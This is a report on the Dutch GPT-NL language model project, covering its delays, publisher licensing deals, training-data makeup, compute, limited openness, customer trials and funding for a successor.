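Smit had expected a first version by the end of 2024. According to IO+'s *GPT-NL in the making* (2025), published that January, the Netherlands would have its own language model during 2025. Training ran from 16 June to 15 December 2025, according to a chart in GPT-NL's slides, so it began at about the time it should have been finishing under Lensink's 2024 timetable.

Collecting the text seems to have caused much of the delay. The data team had no template contract or existing network to copy, and spent a long time explaining the project to libraries, universities, publishers and archives. Lensink said in TNO's progress report that she only became confident about data collection when the news publishers signed. TNO announced that agreement in July 2025, after training had started.

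A beta version followed in February 2026. CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) relayed a report by the technology site Tweakers that the model was ready, but only launching customers, the first organisations to pay for and take part in a trial, could use it. TNO told everyone else, including researchers, to expect a wider release in the second half of the year, and Frank Brinkkemper, the project's research and development manager, spoke of the autumn. By June the KB, the national library, which had just started its own trial, expected the public version at the end of the year.

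No release had been reported by early December. In late November TNO's project page still described the partners as "building" the model and referred readers to the February progress report for its status. A release in the last weeks of December would still meet the target of the second half of 2026.

### The agreement with the publishers

NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers, has an agreement with TNO that covers the national newspapers, the news site NU.nl, RTL Nieuws and the radio station BNR. The slides also mention 25 years of newspaper archives. TNO says no other AI project in the world has agreed terms and payment with all of a country's publishers.

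The publishers had reason to hesitate, because other developers had already taken their articles from the web without paying and used them to build models that compete with the publishers for readers. The publishers also feared that users might extract whole articles from GPT-NL, so TNO built in technical measures against this.

In 2023 Stoop warned that paying for every article would quickly use up the budget. The agreement avoids this by tying the publishers' reward to future sales. According to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), professional users will pay a licence fee, part of which will go to the suppliers of the text. The publishers therefore share the commercial risk. Nothing was on general sale by late 2026, so there can have been little revenue to divide.

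Other suppliers of licensed text sign the same contract, the Content Contributor Agreement. According to Computable, the two sides first agree on the licence terms, under which the supplier can remain the owner. They then sign the contract and transfer the files through a secure link. The developers remove personal data before a final meeting. GPT-NL's published list of suppliers includes the news agency ANP, the central bank DNB, the medical journal NTvG, the legal consultancy ICTRecht and several colleges.

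The research universities are not on that list, although SURF was supposed to connect the project to them. UKB, the consortium of university libraries, had asked its copyright working group which material from the universities' online archives it could offer SURF for training (UKB, 2026). The working group gave its advice on 27 May 2025, less than three weeks before training began, and UKB was still setting out scenarios in February 2026.

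Suppliers may also join the Content Board, which TNO describes as a kind of consortium whose common goal is a successful language model. TNO did not want its relationship with suppliers to end after a single purchase of data. The KB has been on the board since 2024 and says it gets influence over the model's future in return for its out-of-copyright texts.

### What happens when a supplier leaves

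TNO originally planned to let suppliers join and leave whenever they liked. That turned out to be unrealistic, because a text used in training affects billions of weights and nobody can simply delete its influence. To remove a text, TNO would have to spend months retraining the model on Snellius and then make sure every customer switched to the new version.

When a supplier withdraws, either TNO can take measures to stop the supplier's content from reappearing in the model's output, or the supplier can keep receiving payment until a new version comes out. TNO says it wants to avoid a "Hotel California" that nobody can leave, while being honest about what is technically possible.

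Neither option removes the text from the existing weights. Continued payment is a fair response to a publisher that wants more money, but not to one that objects to the model on principle. Blocking the output is also harder to guarantee once customers run GPT-NL on their own servers. TNO gives this as one reason for controlling who gets the weights, because it needs to know whom to tell about an update after a withdrawal.

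### What is in the training text

The team has published the public part of the dataset. TNO had promised it for the first quarter of 2026, and by early June all of it could be downloaded from GPT-NL's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains about 523 billion tokens. The news publishers and other licensed suppliers provided about 25 billion additional tokens, in Dutch. For these, the team publishes only metadata, such as the origin, period and quality of each collection.

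In 2024 Lensink wanted at least 500 billion Dutch tokens, half of the total. The team ended up with about 61 billion, or 11% of the collected text. Computer code makes up 42% and English 38%, and most of the rest is German and Danish. Dutch may have made up a larger share of the text used in training, because the team repeated some collections more often than others.

The Dutch text came from the following sources.

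| Dutch text | Billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Licensed text from news publishers and others | about 25 |
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 |
| Other government and parliamentary documents | 6.7 |
| YouTube transcripts, translated by machine | 6.2 |
| National library and archives | 4.1 |
| Court rulings | 2.3 |
| Sentences generated from the database Wikidata | 1.3 |
| Other | 1.7 |

The shortage of Dutch text results largely from the project's strict copyright rules. Van Oort and colleagues assume that a language model might legally count as an adaptation of its training text. They therefore left out anything whose licence forbids adaptations or commercial use, or requires adaptations to carry the same licence. That last condition excluded Wikipedia. They also searched seven snapshots of the web and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens under Creative Commons licences of all kinds. After they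 applied their own rules and checked the largest sites by hand, 37 million words remained.

To fill the gap, the GPT-NL team used other developers' models, starting with the translation model MADLAD-400, which they used to translate English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch. To replace Wikipedia, they converted facts from Wikidata into simple sentences and had Microsoft's Phi-4 rewrite them. They admit that the results are below human standard, but argue that this is safe because every fact was already in a lawful source. The founders had complained that the Dutch in foreign models was in effect translated, yet such models produced a fifth of the Dutch in GPT-NL's public corpus.

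The team has done fairly well on its promise to remove personal data. It checked a sample of 100 cleaned documents by hand and found no personal details that the software had missed, though the software had sometimes removed harmless text. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the sample was random, finding none in 100 is compatible with misses in up to about 3% of documents, and the collection has some 302 million entries.

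GPT-NL also won recognition at the Dutch Privacy Awards. Privacy First (2026), the foundation behind the awards, reports that the team published a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of privacy risks, covering the whole system. It adds that the Dutch data protection authority has used GPT-NL as an example and that its French counterpart adjusted its guidelines in light of the project's experience. This account relies heavily on the team itself, but outsiders can examine the published assessment.

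### The model

The GPT-NL slides give a dataset of about 540 billion tokens, which fits the figures above, and three passes through it of about a month and a half each. Running the project's 88 H100 chips continuously for those 135 days would take about 285,000 chip-hours. The training chart covers 182 days, which would be 384,000 chip-hours if the chips never stopped. The true figure is probably between the two, since long training runs are usually interrupted. Staff kept a "babysitting" rota through the summer to monitor this run.

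Three passes through 540 billion tokens make about 1.6 trillion, but the chart shows 1.8 trillion. Repetition of some collections may account for the difference. Repetition probably also explains why IO+ described the dataset as nearly two trillion tokens, which is the amount of text the model processed, including repeats.

Pre-training alone does not produce a usable assistant. In an example from the slides, the raw model is asked what year *The Godfather* came out, answers 1972 and then keeps listing later years. Developers usually correct this in three steps. They fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers, then adjust it to people's preferences, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to tasks that software can check. In 2025 the GPT-NL team concentrated on the first step. It collected about 10,000 examples, with one person writing the instruction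 and another the answer, and called the result "quite small". The examples of simplified text were not good.

Another limit is GPT-NL's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The question, any documents and the answer must all fit within 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. That is enough for a government letter, but users would have to enter a long court ruling in parts, while current commercial models can take in whole books.

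Lensink reported in February 2026 that GPT-NL already did better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3" on some tasks, including summarising. No model has that name, but Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) took it to mean GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In an earlier presentation, the GPT-NL project had named GPT-3 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as the minimum to match.

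Lensink called the result remarkable given the budget behind the older model, but GPT-NL took almost as much computing to train. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 2.8 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-NL's 26 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. OpenAI needed only slightly more for GPT-3. The Dutch team could afford this much computing on a small budget because chips had become much better in the meantime.

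In the slides, the team also says that GPT-NL beats OLMo2, a more recent open American model, at summarising. That would be a more impressive result, but the team gives no figures for either comparison. TNO says it uses standard tests such as EuroEval, which compares models across European languages, and corrects for tests that do not suit Dutch. However, its progress report includes no scores, and outsiders cannot run the tests without the weights. There is therefore no public basis for ranking GPT-NL against the free models an organisation could download today.

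### How open is it?

The 2023 plan was for an "open" model. The model's weights are closed, but the team has published its code, and about 95% of the training text is available to anyone under a licence that permits commercial use. This is more than Barbereau and Dom thought possible in 2024. It still falls short of the "completely public" source data that Smit described, particularly for Dutch, because the licensed text, which isn't public, makes up about two-fifths of the Dutch total.

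The weights are available on request under a controlled licence. According to Computer Weekly, the fees are meant to recover the running costs, as the subsidy conditions require, and TNO had not yet set the final price in the spring of 2026. GPT-NL is harder to obtain than most of its competitors but easier to inspect. Anyone can download many of Meta's and Mistral's models, but they will learn little about what those models were trained on.

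The controlled licence follows from the promise of lawful data. TNO cannot give the model away because publishers expect a share of the revenue, and it needs to know who the users are so it can tell them when an archive is withdrawn. The founders could have kept the weights open by using only public text, but they would have lost most of their recent Dutch text.

The plan for free academic and public use, which PONT Data&Privacy reported in 2023, did not last through the trial phase. Launching customers, the largest of which is a ministry, pay for staff hours and a licence, with an optional community fee. TNO has announced a professional licence and separate access for research, but in February it did not say whether researchers would have to pay. In 2023 the assessment committee had asked for more detail on outsiders' access, and three years later the most important terms were still missing.

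### The trials

TNO began the first five trials, which it calls feasibility studies, in February 2026. In each, a TNO team installs the model on the customer's own machines, tests it for three to six months and then adapts it to the task.

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations paid for three of the trials. In the first, TNO is testing whether GPT-NL can add anything to the answers of Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use to answer residents' questions. Gem held almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. The second compares GPT-NL with the best model now available in HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write clear letters about matters such as debts and benefits. The third compares GPT-NL's answers with those of the current commercial model in a digital assistant that answers questions using information from the government website Overheid.nl.

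The other two customers, the NFI and TNO, were founders of the project. The NFI is fine-tuning GPT-NL on forensic data to see whether it classifies evidence better than the models investigators already use. TNO's trial covers the exceptions to its "Copilot, tenzij" ("Copilot, unless") rule, but TNO had not chosen a specific task when the trial began.

All the money for the first five trials came from the founders or from a single ministry. Computer Weekly called this pragmatic but noted that it left the model's wider appeal untested. The tasks were better chosen than the customers, because three of the trials set GPT-NL against a model already in use, a comparison the benchmarks do not provide.

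Brinkkemper wanted ten launching customers, including large financial institutions and companies. In June 2026 the KB counted only four organisations with trials: itself, the ministry, TNO and the NFI. The KB's study, due to run until mid-November, examined whether GPT-NL could help people search part of Delpher, its online collection of old newspapers, books and magazines. It used only material more than 140 years old, which avoids copyright problems but is very different from modern office Dutch. In November TNO announced a trial in the newsrooms of DPG Media, a large news publisher, to see whether the model can support journalists without compromising their tone and standards. DPG Media is a private company, but it also belongs to the industry that supplies text for the model.

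TNO does not appear to have published results from any of these trials, although the first five should have finished their initial tests by August. The best available indication is Lensink's talk in April. According to IO+, she said that GPT-NL did well at summarising and at answering questions when it had enough relevant text to work from. It could perform poorly without clear input, and simplification still needed work, which is a concern for HIP in particular.

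### Money for a successor

In the short term, the team wants to add speech and improve the model's ability to answer from documents it retrieves. It intends to start collecting text for version 2.0 after the wider release. Its larger ambition is the multilingual "GPT-EU", which according to IO+ will need more data, partners and capabilities.

It will also need money. Lensink said many people had only gradually realised that the work does not end with a first version, and that it requires a lot of capital and a long commitment. Licence fees are unlikely to pay for a successor while the first model is not on general sale, and TNO's bid for GenAI4NL failed in 2025. The Ministry of the Interior has paid for trials, but no one has publicly committed the money to train another model.
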